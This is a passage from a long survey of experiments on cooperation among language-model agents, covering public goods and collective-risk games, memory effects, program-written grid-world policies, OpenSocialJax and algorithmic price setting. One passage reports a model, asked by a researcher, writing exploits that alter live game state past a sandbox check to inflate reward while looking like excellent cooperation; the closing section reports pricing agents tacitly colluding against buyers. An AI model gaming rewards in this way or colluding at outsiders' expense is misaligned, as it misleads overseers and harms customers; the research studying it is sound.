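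The prompts described the rules and the history but gave the agents no goal. A model that contributes nothing has taken its own tokens as the goal, while one that contributes 18 has apparently adopted a different goal. The experiment therefore measures which goal a model adopts as well as how it plays. The program also shuffled the agents' identifiers every round, which made reciprocity difficult because no agent could track a particular co-player over time.

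### Defection with and without a remedy

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, did state a goal. They told each model to maximise its own points and tested four dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** both players get 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0.
- **Public goods game:** three players each decide whether to contribute.
- **Trust game:** one player decides whether to invest, and the other whether to share the return.
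- **Traveler's dilemma:** two players each claim between 2 and 5 dollars. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gets a bonus of 2 and the higher one a penalty of 2. Undercutting a claim of 5 with a claim of 4 yields 6, and the same reasoning leads step by step down to 2.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, a small Qwen3 model and the much older GPT-4o. In a single round, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly always. Defecting was the logical choice because the goal in the prompt was to earn points, and defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns one point more whatever the partner does.

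The researchers then added four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile. In the first, agents played repeatedly with the same partner, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat of permanent defection is enough to sustain cooperation once that chance exceeds 50 per cent.

Under reputation, players changed partners every round but saw the new partner's record. Under mediation, they could let a mediator choose their move, following a plan everyone knew in advance. In a good plan for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone, so delegating never earns less than playing for oneself.

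Contracts were the fourth mechanism. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects pays the other 1.5. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 2, while defecting yields 1.5 instead of 3. Against a defector, cooperating yields 1.5, while defecting yields 1 because the two payments cancel out. The models themselves had to propose the mediators and contracts and vote on them.

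The table gives the average payoff over all four dilemmas, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
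| Reputation, with records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

No model changed how it played during the selection. The scores rose because models that handled the mechanisms badly became rare.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that each mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium (for reputation, in the version with fuller records), provided that, in repeated play, another round is likely enough. But universal defection remains an equilibrium. A model that defects in a repeated game may therefore be giving the best reply to partners who defect. In that case, the group has failed to select the better equilibrium, but no single player has made an error. Defecting under a signed contract like the one above, however, is a mistake, because it lowers the defector's score whatever the other player does.

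Some of the play under reputation seems to reflect a third problem, poor strategy. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners with no record yet. Reputation can't sustain cooperation if a good record earns worse treatment than none. Cooperation under reputation also rose when another round became less likely, the reverse of what theory predicts. Each combination of models, game and mechanism ran only three times, so the averages are much more reliable than the results for any single pairing.

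Tewolde and colleagues added a Stag Hunt as a check, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to hunt the stag. In this game, a player whose partner cooperates does best by cooperating too, so these failures can't be explained by saying that defection always gives a higher payoff.

### Contributions that ignore the stakes

Models can also cooperate when cooperating makes no sense. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool held less than 120 units at the end, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with probability p.

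A player who contributes an equal share of the target gives 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average, which is 36 at a risk of 10 per cent, 20 at 50 per cent and 4 at 90 per cent. A group that wants to maximise its average payoff should therefore give nothing when the risk is below 50 per cent and exactly 120 when it is above. However, everyone giving nothing remains an equilibrium at any risk below 100 per cent.

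Huynh and colleagues tested five models that are plausible choices for running many agents cheaply. In groups of identical copies, four of the models contributed about 20 units at every risk level above zero. Strong aversion to losing everything could explain this, but not why four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing had no benefit.

The researchers then removed the normative language and the name of the game from the prompt. In a further version, they told each player that only its own final cash mattered. The table shows the average total contribution per player, out of 40.

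| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

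Adding one sentence about the goal to the prompt almost eliminated the pointless payments by Claude and Gemini, so their disposition to pay was easy to override. But only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving its full share at high risk. In separate calls during games with the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified the more profitable of two plans and changed their answer with the risk, but their contributions stayed almost the same. Ignorance of the payoffs therefore doesn't fully explain how much they gave.

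The models did respond to their partners. When Huynh and colleagues placed one model among five scripted players, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, and risk explained very little. With partners who always gave 4, GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 4.5 units in a whole game. With partners who gave nothing, Qwen still contributed 12 units after the target had become unreachable. The prompt didn't display the running total, so some late contributions may be arithmetic errors.

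In mixed groups, a habit that looked harmless elsewhere could make the whole group fail. Qwen usually gave 2 units a round and then nothing in the last round. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target exactly, but when one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded. Testing Gemini with copies of itself had not shown that its success depended on every agent doing the same thing.

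### What a longer record does

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *COOPSHIFT*, found that a longer record of the past often reduces cooperation, even though an agent needs some memory to respond to its partner. They call this effect the memory curse. They compared seven families of openly available models at three stages of training: the base model, which has learned only to predict text; the model after training on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning); and the model after further training with preferences or rewards.

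Copies of each model played for 200 rounds, seeing either the last two rounds or the last forty. Over six games with two choices each, the longer record lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point for base models, 8 points after fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and 11 after the final stage. At both later stages, the decline was larger than the base model's in six of the seven model families. Most of the increase in this effect came before any training on rewards.

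Liu and colleagues suggest that mutual withdrawal may be responsible. If one agent defects by accident in round 50, a partner that sees only the last two rounds no longer sees the defection in round 53, while one that sees the last forty still sees it in round 90. If the partner withdraws because of that old defection, it adds a new one to the record the first agent sees. This explanation fits the result, but testing it would require deleting single defections from the record and continuing the game.

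Base models also cooperated more in absolute terms when they saw forty rounds. In the public goods game with the most favourable payoffs, they contributed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 43 and 42 per cent at the later stages. When the private return on a contribution halved, the base rate fell by only about 3 points, while the later rates fell by about 10, so part of the base models' apparent generosity may be insensitivity to payoffs. They did respond to payoffs in another game, where their rate of volunteering fell from 81 to 70 per cent as volunteering reduced their payoff by more.

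In a further test, Liu and colleagues told models that they were in the last round of a public goods game and either showed or hid the past rounds. Keeping one's contribution in the last round earns more regardless of what happened before. Showing the past rounds lowered contributions by an average of 16 points after fine-tuning and 12 after the final stage, though model families varied so widely that neither average is typical. The models therefore don't use the record only to judge whether cooperation will benefit them later. They also seem to continue a pattern of withdrawal. These were small models, with at most about 8 billion weights, and stronger ones may handle long records better.

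Cooperation in a single decision poorly predicted cooperation over many rounds. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, models from the final training stage volunteered slightly more often than fine-tuned models when asked once, but 7 percentage points less often in repeated play.

### Strategies written in advance

Researchers can avoid the trouble with long prompts by asking the model for a complete strategy before the game. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025) did this for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to groups of up to 256 agents. A model described a strategy in words, then turned it into a program. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that favours the group.

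Because each player had only two possible moves, the researchers could run each program against every sequence of opponents' behaviour in a seven-round, four-player game, 5,461 situations in all. This shows the program's strategy, not just how often it cooperates. In the public goods game, the typical group-minded strategies of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini resembled "cooperate if at least one opponent did so last round". Those of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were closer to "cooperate only if all three did". Both rules can sustain full cooperation among copies, but one defector is enough to end it under Gemini's rule.

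Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude (selfish or group-minded) of users whose agents earned more. The table shows where the population's total payoff fell between the lowest and highest possible, and how many users had chosen group-minded agents by the end.

| Game | Payoff, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
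|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

A larger group directly reduces the incentive to contribute. In their public goods game, a contribution doubles in value before everyone shares it, so contributors get back half of what they put in when the group has four members and about 3 per cent when it has 64. Larger groups are also less likely to consist entirely of group-minded agents by chance. If half the users have such agents, one in sixteen groups of four consists entirely of them and earns enough for others to imitate, but this practically never happens with groups of 64.

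Huynh and colleagues found that a larger population could help cooperation when groups stayed at six agents. In a population of six, all of an agent's rivals are in its own group, where whoever gives least earns most. In a population of thirty, imitators also compare earnings across groups, and at moderate and high risk selection favoured Gemini, which reliably gave its share. This finding need not conflict with that of Willis and colleagues, who enlarged the groups themselves, which dilutes each agent's influence on the result.

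### Why the findings seem to conflict

In these experiments, some reasoning models free-ride, some recent models defect whether or not they reason, and some recent models contribute to a fund that protects nothing. Differences in the payoffs and in the goal given in the prompt explain much of this disagreement. Tewolde and colleagues asked models to earn points in games where defection earns more. Huynh and colleagues' original prompt gave no personal goal, told players that the group "must" reach its target, and hinted at an equal split. Running both sets of games with both kinds of prompt on the same models would show how much of the disagreement remains.

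Reasoning alone is a weak explanation. Gemini 3 Flash earned about the same with and without it under repetition (0.63 and 0.65) and under mediation (0.87 and 0.85). In GovSim, models with reasoning-oriented training even did better than general-purpose models of similar size, according to van Erven (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*. This may be because calculation helps a model pursue whatever goal it has adopted. In a fishery, it can show that a large catch today leaves nothing for tomorrow, whereas in the public goods game of Piedrahita and colleagues it shows that a contributed token mostly benefits others.

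The evidence that newer models cooperate less is weaker than it appears. In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, Willis and colleagues reported that newer models tended to produce worse collective outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. The revised version omits this comparison and compares three current models instead. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most single-round games. But it sometimes identified the better move and then picked a move at random to "stay unpredictable", so some of its cooperation was due to chance. It also did worst under mediation and contracts, where cooperating would have earned it more.

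Release date is also a proxy for changes in training. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence because they compare the same model across training stages. Their results suggest that training on examples of good answers is an important step, but don't identify which features of the examples matter. Piche and colleagues found that training directly on the payoffs of a dilemma can also make models greedier.

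Some changes of wording clearly affect what models do, but not all of them. Models still made most of the zero-risk payments when the language was neutral, but made far fewer when a goal was stated. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), telling some models that they were playing against themselves measurably changed contributions to a public good. This information did not change the rules or the payoffs, though a model might reasonably expect a copy of itself to choose as it does.

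It is harder to rule out that models are recognising a famous game. Models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that its simplicity or its frequency in training texts may be the reason. Huynh and colleagues' neutral prompt removed the name of their game with little effect on most models' average contributions, but a model could still recognise the rules. Their zero-risk condition is a better test because it keeps the familiar game but makes the familiar answer wrong. Four models still gave that answer, which recognition and a general habit of contributing one's share would explain equally well. A game with invented rules and the same payoffs could distinguish the two explanations, because only a general habit should carry over to it.

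### Steering a group towards a better equilibrium

When a group of models can settle on either a good or a bad equilibrium, an outsider might try to influence which one. In *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games* (2026), Liu, Riemer and colleagues presented a controller that decides when to intervene in repeated games between language models. They trained it by reinforcement learning on the group's welfare alone, without access to the players' internal workings. One version considers later rounds when evaluating an intervention, and the other counts only the immediate reward.

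In classical matrix games, the version that considers later rounds did better than either never or always intervening. It matched hand-written mediators of middling quality without adjustment for each game. Both versions learned to intervene where models had trouble coordinating and to stay out where models coordinated on their own. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, players choose whether to let a mediator make their moves.

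The controller beat the best hand-written mediator when the prompt suited it, but it generalised poorly to other prompts. This is unsurprising, because a single sentence about goals shifted contributions so much in the collective-risk game. A controller that has learned when one group of models needs help may have learned mostly about the prompt those models received.

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, study the problem mathematically. Their mediator doesn't know what the players want and sees only how each game ends. She gives recommendations and promises payments, learns the players' preferences from the outcomes, and guides them towards the equilibrium she prefers. Her average payment per round is guaranteed to shrink towards zero at a rate of roughly T^(−1/8) over T rounds, so halving it takes about 256 times as many rounds.

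The theory assumes that players adapt to incentives. But several models in the collective-risk game hardly changed their contributions when the stakes rose from 10 to 90 per cent, and a mediator's small payments might not change their behaviour either. The mediator also maximises her own utility, which coincides with the group's welfare only if she has chosen that welfare as her aim.

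## Language models that must move through a grid world

In a text game, a model that decides to contribute only has to say so. In Clean Up, it would also have to find the river, face the waste and fire its beam many times. For pixel-learning agents, the difficulty of such skills could help decide whether a group cooperated, but a language model can describe the dilemma before it takes a step. How much execution still matters to it depends on how much of the work the surrounding program does. Researchers have tried three arrangements:

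- The model chooses subgoals, such as a place to go, and ordinary code finds the path.
- The model writes a whole policy as a program, which then plays without it.
- The model names every single movement.

### Subgoals carried out by code

In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) put three agents in Commons Harvest. OpenAI's GPT-4 chose their actions, and the older GPT-3.5 did most of the planning and reflection. The models had trouble reasoning about a map made of symbols, so the researchers described each object in a sentence with its coordinates. An agent could go to a position, explore, stay put or immobilise another player. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that apples regrow near other apples and never grow back in a patch that has been eaten bare.

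Over ten simulations per condition, agents with no assigned personality earned the most, agents told to be selfish came next, and agents told to be cooperative earned the least. The cooperative agents rarely attacked anyone. Mosquera and colleagues suggest that the models equate cooperation with not attacking, even when an attack is the only defence against an uncooperative player. But all three agents in these runs had the same instruction, so no single agent was set up as the uncooperative one. Attacks may instead have helped by removing harvesters from the map, as they did for the agents that learned from pixels in Perolat and colleagues' study.

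The researchers also counted how often an agent moved towards the nearest apple when that apple was the last on its tree. This hardly differed between personalities, although the word "cooperative" did change how the agents treated one another.

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, gave GPT-4 more help in understanding its co-players. The model writes down several hypotheses about a co-player's strategy and predicts the co-player's next choice from each. The program then updates each hypothesis's score V, using r = 1 for a correct prediction and r = −1 for a wrong one:

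$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

A hypothesis guides the agent's plans once its score reaches 0.7, which takes four correct predictions in a row if it starts at zero. Code that uses a pathfinding algorithm carries out the plans.

One of the four test games was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players walk around collecting tokens for cooperation or defection before they meet. Cross and colleagues' agent did better than other language-model agents and had the highest score in five of ten scenarios. When some co-players defected at first, it defected too until they began to cooperate, then cooperated with them. But OPRE, a reinforcement-learning method, earned the most reward overall. Cross and colleagues suggested in 2024 that OPRE collected tokens more efficiently. Their own agent often found a good hypothesis about its partner but then lost reward by crossing the map for tokens when others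 lay closer.

### Policies written as programs

A model that writes a program can avoid most of this clumsiness. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write Python policies for Gathering and Clean Up with ten agents. The programs could read the whole map and call ready-made pathfinding functions. All ten agents ran the same program, which the model revised three times, each time after a test.

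The model received one of two forms of feedback. The first contained its previous program and the average reward per agent. The second added the measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace that Perolat and colleagues proposed. Both prompts included the instruction to maximise reward per agent. The table gives the group's total reward per time step, averaged over three runs.

| Game | Model | First program, no feedback | Reward only | Reward and social measures |
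|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Gathering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Clean Up | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Clean Up | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |

The social measures made little difference in Gathering but seemed to help in Clean Up. Gallego argues that a group in Clean Up can earn the same low reward with too few cleaners or too many, so the model can't tell from the reward alone which way to adjust. Low sustainability indicates too little cleaning, and low equality indicates too much, because the cleaners then lose a lot of reward. The explanation is sensible, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, because Gemini's individual results ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 without the measures and from 1.44 to 3.49 with them.

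The programs differed in ways consistent with their scores. Given the social measures, a model wrote a Gathering policy that assigned each agent the apples closest to it and never fired the beam. Its Clean Up policy assigned more agents to clean as pollution rose. Given reward alone, a model wrote elaborate combat rules for Gathering and a Clean Up policy that allowed only four of the ten agents to clean.

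Two months later, Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, handed the design of the whole procedure to a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6. It rewrote the prompts, the feedback and the helper functions that the program-writing model received, and kept changes that improved a fixed score. In some runs the score was the group's total reward, and in others it was the reward of the worst-off agent. These are the averages for Clean Up, with two runs for each objective:

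| Program-writing model | Objective | Group reward per step | Equality | Worst-off agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Group total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Group total | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

When the coding agent pursued the group total, it settled on permanent cleaners, who paid for everyone else's apples. When it pursued the worst-off agent's reward, it added an explicit fairness mechanism in all four runs, and in three of them this was a rota. With ten agents numbered i = 0 to 9, two cleaners at a time and shifts of 50 steps, agent i cleans at time t if

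$$\big(i + \lfloor t/50 \rfloor\big) \bmod 10 < 2$$

Each agent then cleans for 100 of every 500 steps. With Gemini, this fairness cost the group almost nothing.

### Why a good joint program is not an equilibrium

No agent in these experiments could refuse its cleaning shift, so the rota does not show that self-interested agents would solve the social dilemma. Suppose a cleaning shot reduces the cleaner's reward by 1, as it does in this version of Clean Up, and produces three extra apples that spread evenly over ten agents. The group gains 2 and the cleaner loses 0.7. A program-writer that maximises the group's average reward would keep the shot, but a selfish agent that controlled only its own behaviour would drop it. Gallego acknowledges this, describing the cooperation as the result of joint optimisation rather than an equilibrium among self-interested agents.

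The rota also depends only on an agent's number and the time. If one agent skipped its shifts, the other nine would go on cleaning at the scheduled times, so the rule includes no punishment to deter shirking. One could measure the temptation to shirk by keeping nine copies of the program fixed and asking a model to rewrite the tenth to increase that agent's own reward. Willis and colleagues allowed something similar in simpler games, where users could switch to programs that earned more. In large groups, most users ended up with selfish programs.

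Having a model write programs also creates a risk that doesn't arise when it names its moves. Each policy in the March experiments received the live game as an object it could alter. The automatic safety check blocked access to files and the network, but it couldn't distinguish reading the game's data from changing it. Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to exploit this, and it wrote five attacks. One made apples appear at every step, which raised the attacker's reward from 17 to 999 among nine simple apple collectors. Because everyone could eat the extra apples, the group's efficiency was also higher than with any of the ordinary programs, and a researcher who looked only at the social measures would have mistaken the attack for excellent cooperation.

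Gallego found no such cheating in the ordinary experiments, where nobody had asked for it, or in the final procedures from any of the twelve follow-up runs. This is mildly reassuring, though the same coding agent produced all twelve procedures.

### Naming each movement under hidden rules

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose its own movements and adds rules that the model has to discover. Leibo is one of the paper's four authors. The test has two games, each with five agents.

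In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five hues and three shades. Agents must turn dark waste into medium, medium into light, and light into water, using different tools. An agent makes a tool by picking up two of four basic tools in the right order. Seven of the 16 possible ordered pairs work, and an agent finds out what a pair does by firing at waste. The seven effects can be assigned to pairs in 16!/9! = 57,657,600 ways.

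In OpenHarvest, apples come in five colours and go through three stages of ripeness before they rot. For each colour, the game randomly ranks the stages by reward and, separately, by how fast an eaten apple regrows. This gives (3!)¹⁰ = 60,466,176 sets of rules.

The prompts explained the dilemmas to the agents. The OpenHarvest prompt said that a patch eaten bare never produces anything again, and the OpenCleanup prompt said that cleaning helps everyone. Both prompts also said that an agent's score counted only what it ate itself, so an agent that let others clean was pursuing the goal it had been given.

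At each step, the model received a text map of the 11-by-11 area it could see, a list of possible actions with their immediate effects, and a record of what it had learned about the rules. It replied with one action and could edit its own notes. The agents could not send messages. A trial lasted at most 400 steps. The game then restarted with the same map and rules, and each agent carried over a short list of lessons. Every model played in teams of five copies of itself, for five trials on each of three random seeds.

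The table shows the results for the eight models. The second column gives the steps spent making tools per waste cell cleared or lightened, so a low number means skilful work. The last three columns are for OpenHarvest, where the return is in points per agent.

| Model | Tool-making steps per cell | Total cleaning, trial 2 to trial 5 | Payoffs known at the end | Apples eaten at best stage | Return |
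|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.58 | slightly lower | 76% | 72% | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 1.36 | lower | 78% | 52% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.08 | lower | 72% | 46% | 9.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2.09 | lower | 63% | 42% | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.35 | lower | 76% | 37% | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.00 | slightly lower | 73% | 37% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 10.15 | higher | 69% | 37% | 8.4 |
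| Gemma 4 31B | 1.71 | steady | 71% | 35% | 8.3 |

Claude Opus 5.5 also had the highest returns in OpenCleanup. Its teams ate their first apple at about step 157 in the first trial and at about step 47 in later ones. Almost every model improved from the first trial to the second, when agents already knew the map and some of the tools, but several did worse after that.

The decline went along with a change in who cleaned. If sᵢ is agent i's share of the team's cleaning, Guo and colleagues define the effective number of cleaners as

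$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

This number is 5 when all five agents clean equally, and 2.5 when one does 60 per cent of the cleaning and the others do 10 per cent each. It fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B. The fall could reflect a sensible division of labour, so the total amount of cleaning also matters. Claude and Gemma kept total cleaning high, and their returns held or rose. In the teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek, both cleaning and returns fell, as expected with free-riding.

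In OpenHarvest, every team ate its last apple before the trial ended. Most did so early in every trial and did not improve with experience. Claude's orchards lasted much longer, especially in the second trial. But dividing the returns by the average points per apple suggests that each Claude agent ate only about 16 apples, compared with about 14 for the others. Much of Claude's lead in returns came from eating apples at the right stage of ripeness, so its return is a poor measure of its restraint.

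### What the agents' notes explain

A team can ruin an orchard because its members don't understand how apples grow, or because they understand and eat too many anyway. The agents' notes help to distinguish these cases for Claude. After the first trial, one agent blamed itself and a rival for stripping a patch, and wrote that it should never take the last three apples. From the third trial on, almost all of Claude's agents concluded that saving apples wasn't worthwhile because others would take them. They still remembered the rule about regrowth, but had learned that their rivals, copies of the same model, did not hold back enough.

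That conclusion fits the incentives. Guo and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram using GPT-6-Luna agents, some told to care about the group and others only about themselves. In OpenHarvest, the selfish agents earned more than the group-minded ones, no matter how many of the other agents cared about the group.

The notes from OpenCleanup show similar understanding in agents that stopped contributing. In one trial, a GPT-6-Luna agent ate 39 apples without entering the river. A teammate cleared 49 cells, spent 114 steps in or beside the river and ate nothing. The first agent wrote that it could rely on others to clean. It had noticed that harvesting was rewarded, but it could not see its teammate's score or how its own harvest would suffer if the teammate stopped cleaning.

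The cause is less clear for the other models in OpenHarvest. They knew about as many of the payoffs as Claude did, yet ate 38 to 55 per cent of their apples before the best stage. They may have failed to use what they knew, or they may have eaten early in case a rival took the apples first. Testing one agent alone in the orchard would distinguish between these explanations. Perolat and colleagues ran that control with an agent that learned from pixels, and it harvested sustainably, but every experiment in *OpenSocialJax* used teams of five.

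Notes are also imperfect evidence of behaviour. A GLM-5.3-Flash agent planned in detail how it would clean in the third trial, then cleared no waste.

### One careful agent among four others

Guo and colleagues also formed mixed teams, in which one Claude Opus 5.5 agent played with one agent each from Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6-Sol. In OpenCleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

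The paper concludes that Claude sustained the public good against its own interest. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because Claude could not choose to play with copies of itself. Whether cleaning was against its interest depends on how much it would have earned with the same partners if it had stopped. In the Schelling diagram for OpenCleanup, a lone cooperator earned more than an agent in a group where nobody cooperated, so there was greed but no fear. Cleaning may therefore have been Claude's best response to partners who wouldn't clean. Replacing Claude with an agent that never cleans would show whether one of the others would have cleaned instead.

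In OpenHarvest, Claude's advantage disappeared. The mixed team exhausted the orchard as quickly as the weaker models did on their own, and Claude's agents soon wrote that the apples they spared mostly went to others. One agent's restraint can't leave enough apples for five when the other four keep eating them, whereas one agent can clean a river for the whole group.

An agent could try to drive the others away with a beam, which in OpenHarvest puts a rival out of action for 12 steps and sends it back to a starting point. In Commons Harvest, agents that learned from pixels used a similar beam to preserve the apples by keeping one another away, after well over a thousand episodes of training. A Claude agent noted that hitting the worst offender once or twice had not stopped it. Five trials may be too few for agents to develop this territorial solution, and a model that associates cooperation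 with not attacking, as the 2024 agents apparently did, may never seriously try it.

### Whether difficulty still shapes the outcome

The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, plainly struggled with the tools. It needed about 21 pick-ups for every working tool, when two are normally enough, and its cleaning rose over the trials as it mastered them. We can infer little about such a team's willingness to cooperate from a low score.

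Difficulty explains much less about the stronger models. GPT-6-Sol made its tools with the least wasted effort of the eight models, yet its teams cleaned less as the trials went on. Gemma was slightly less efficient and kept cleaning. If lack of skill were the main obstacle, GPT-6-Sol's teams should not have been among those that cut back. Knowing how to clean let these agents produce apples, but it did not determine which of them would do the cleaning.

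Small differences in skill may still help to settle which agents clean and which harvest. One GPT-6-Sol agent fired eight shots without clearing any waste, saw that three teammates had found working tools, and decided to let them do most of the cleaning. These teammates were copies of it with the same abilities and goal, but they had been luckier in their experiments. Such luck could determine the agents' roles in a game where some can profitably clean while others harvest.

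Guo and colleagues report that, within a team, agents that knew more tool recipes also picked up tools more often, which fits this idea. However, agents learn recipes only from their own shots, so those who clean more will also know more recipes. Giving every agent all the recipes at the start would test the idea. If the roles then became more even, or fell to different agents, early luck probably mattered.

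These results come from three seeds per game, so the differences between mid-ranked models may be due to chance. The models also used different amounts of reasoning, and DeepSeek ran without its reasoning mode. The agents get a text map and an automatic record of discoveries, so they don't need to learn much of what agents trained on pixels had to learn, such as telling an apple from a wall. An agent that had to work from an image might fail for reasons that wouldn't show up in these experiments.

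The agents also could not send each other messages, although researchers had replaced pixel-learning agents with language models in large part because language models can make promises and complaints. The GPT-6-Luna agent that cleared 49 cells and ate nothing could not tell its teammates this. Letting each agent send one message between trials, with everything else unchanged, would show whether a complaint brings the others back to the river.

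## Cooperation among agents at the expense of outsiders

Agents that keep a river clean help everyone who eats the apples. Two shops that both keep their prices high are cooperating too, since each passes up the chance to undercut the other, but their customers pay for it. Seen from outside, this is collusion. An invented example with two sellers and a group of buyers shows how the same choice can be both:

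| Sellers' prices | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| One high, one low | 0 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Both low | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

The sellers face a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other, in which setting a high price is the cooperative choice. When both switch from low to high prices, they gain 4 in total and the buyers lose 6. A researcher who measured only the sellers' cooperation rate, total reward and equality would report complete success. Repetition, reciprocity and binding contracts, which help players cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, would also help these sellers keep prices high.

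The buyers could offer the sellers 5 in total to charge low prices. The sellers would then have 7 instead of 6, and the buyers 5 instead of 4. But if there are thousands of buyers, each would rather let the others pay, so the buyers face a public goods dilemma of their own.

### Algorithms that set prices

In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learning agents setting prices in a repeated market can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to. The agents learned to punish price cuts by lowering their own prices for several periods, which resembles tit-for-tat. Critics doubted that firms would use such agents, because the agents need long and costly training and competitors can exploit them.

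A pretrained language model needs no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the same kind of market. Each agent set one firm's price in each of 300 periods. It received both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The prompt set the goal of maximising long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or identifying the competitor as a computer. The agents could not exchange messages.

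In the main experiment, each unit cost 1 to make (in one of the currency scales used), and firm i sold

$$q_i = 100\,\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

units at prices p₁ and p₂. From this formula one can calculate what is at stake. Buyers' surplus is the standard measure of how much more the goods are worth to buyers than they pay for them.

| | Single-period equilibrium | Prices that maximise joint profit |
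|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Profit per firm | 22.3 | 33.7 |
| Buyers' surplus | 71.5 | 32.7 |

The two firms earn about 23 more per period in the second column than in the first, and buyers are about 39 worse off, so this market has the same structure as the invented example.

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. With the first prompt, prices were much higher and total profits came close to the maximum. Fish and colleagues report that the findings also hold with the newer GPT-5.2, uneven demand, and two different pricing algorithms.

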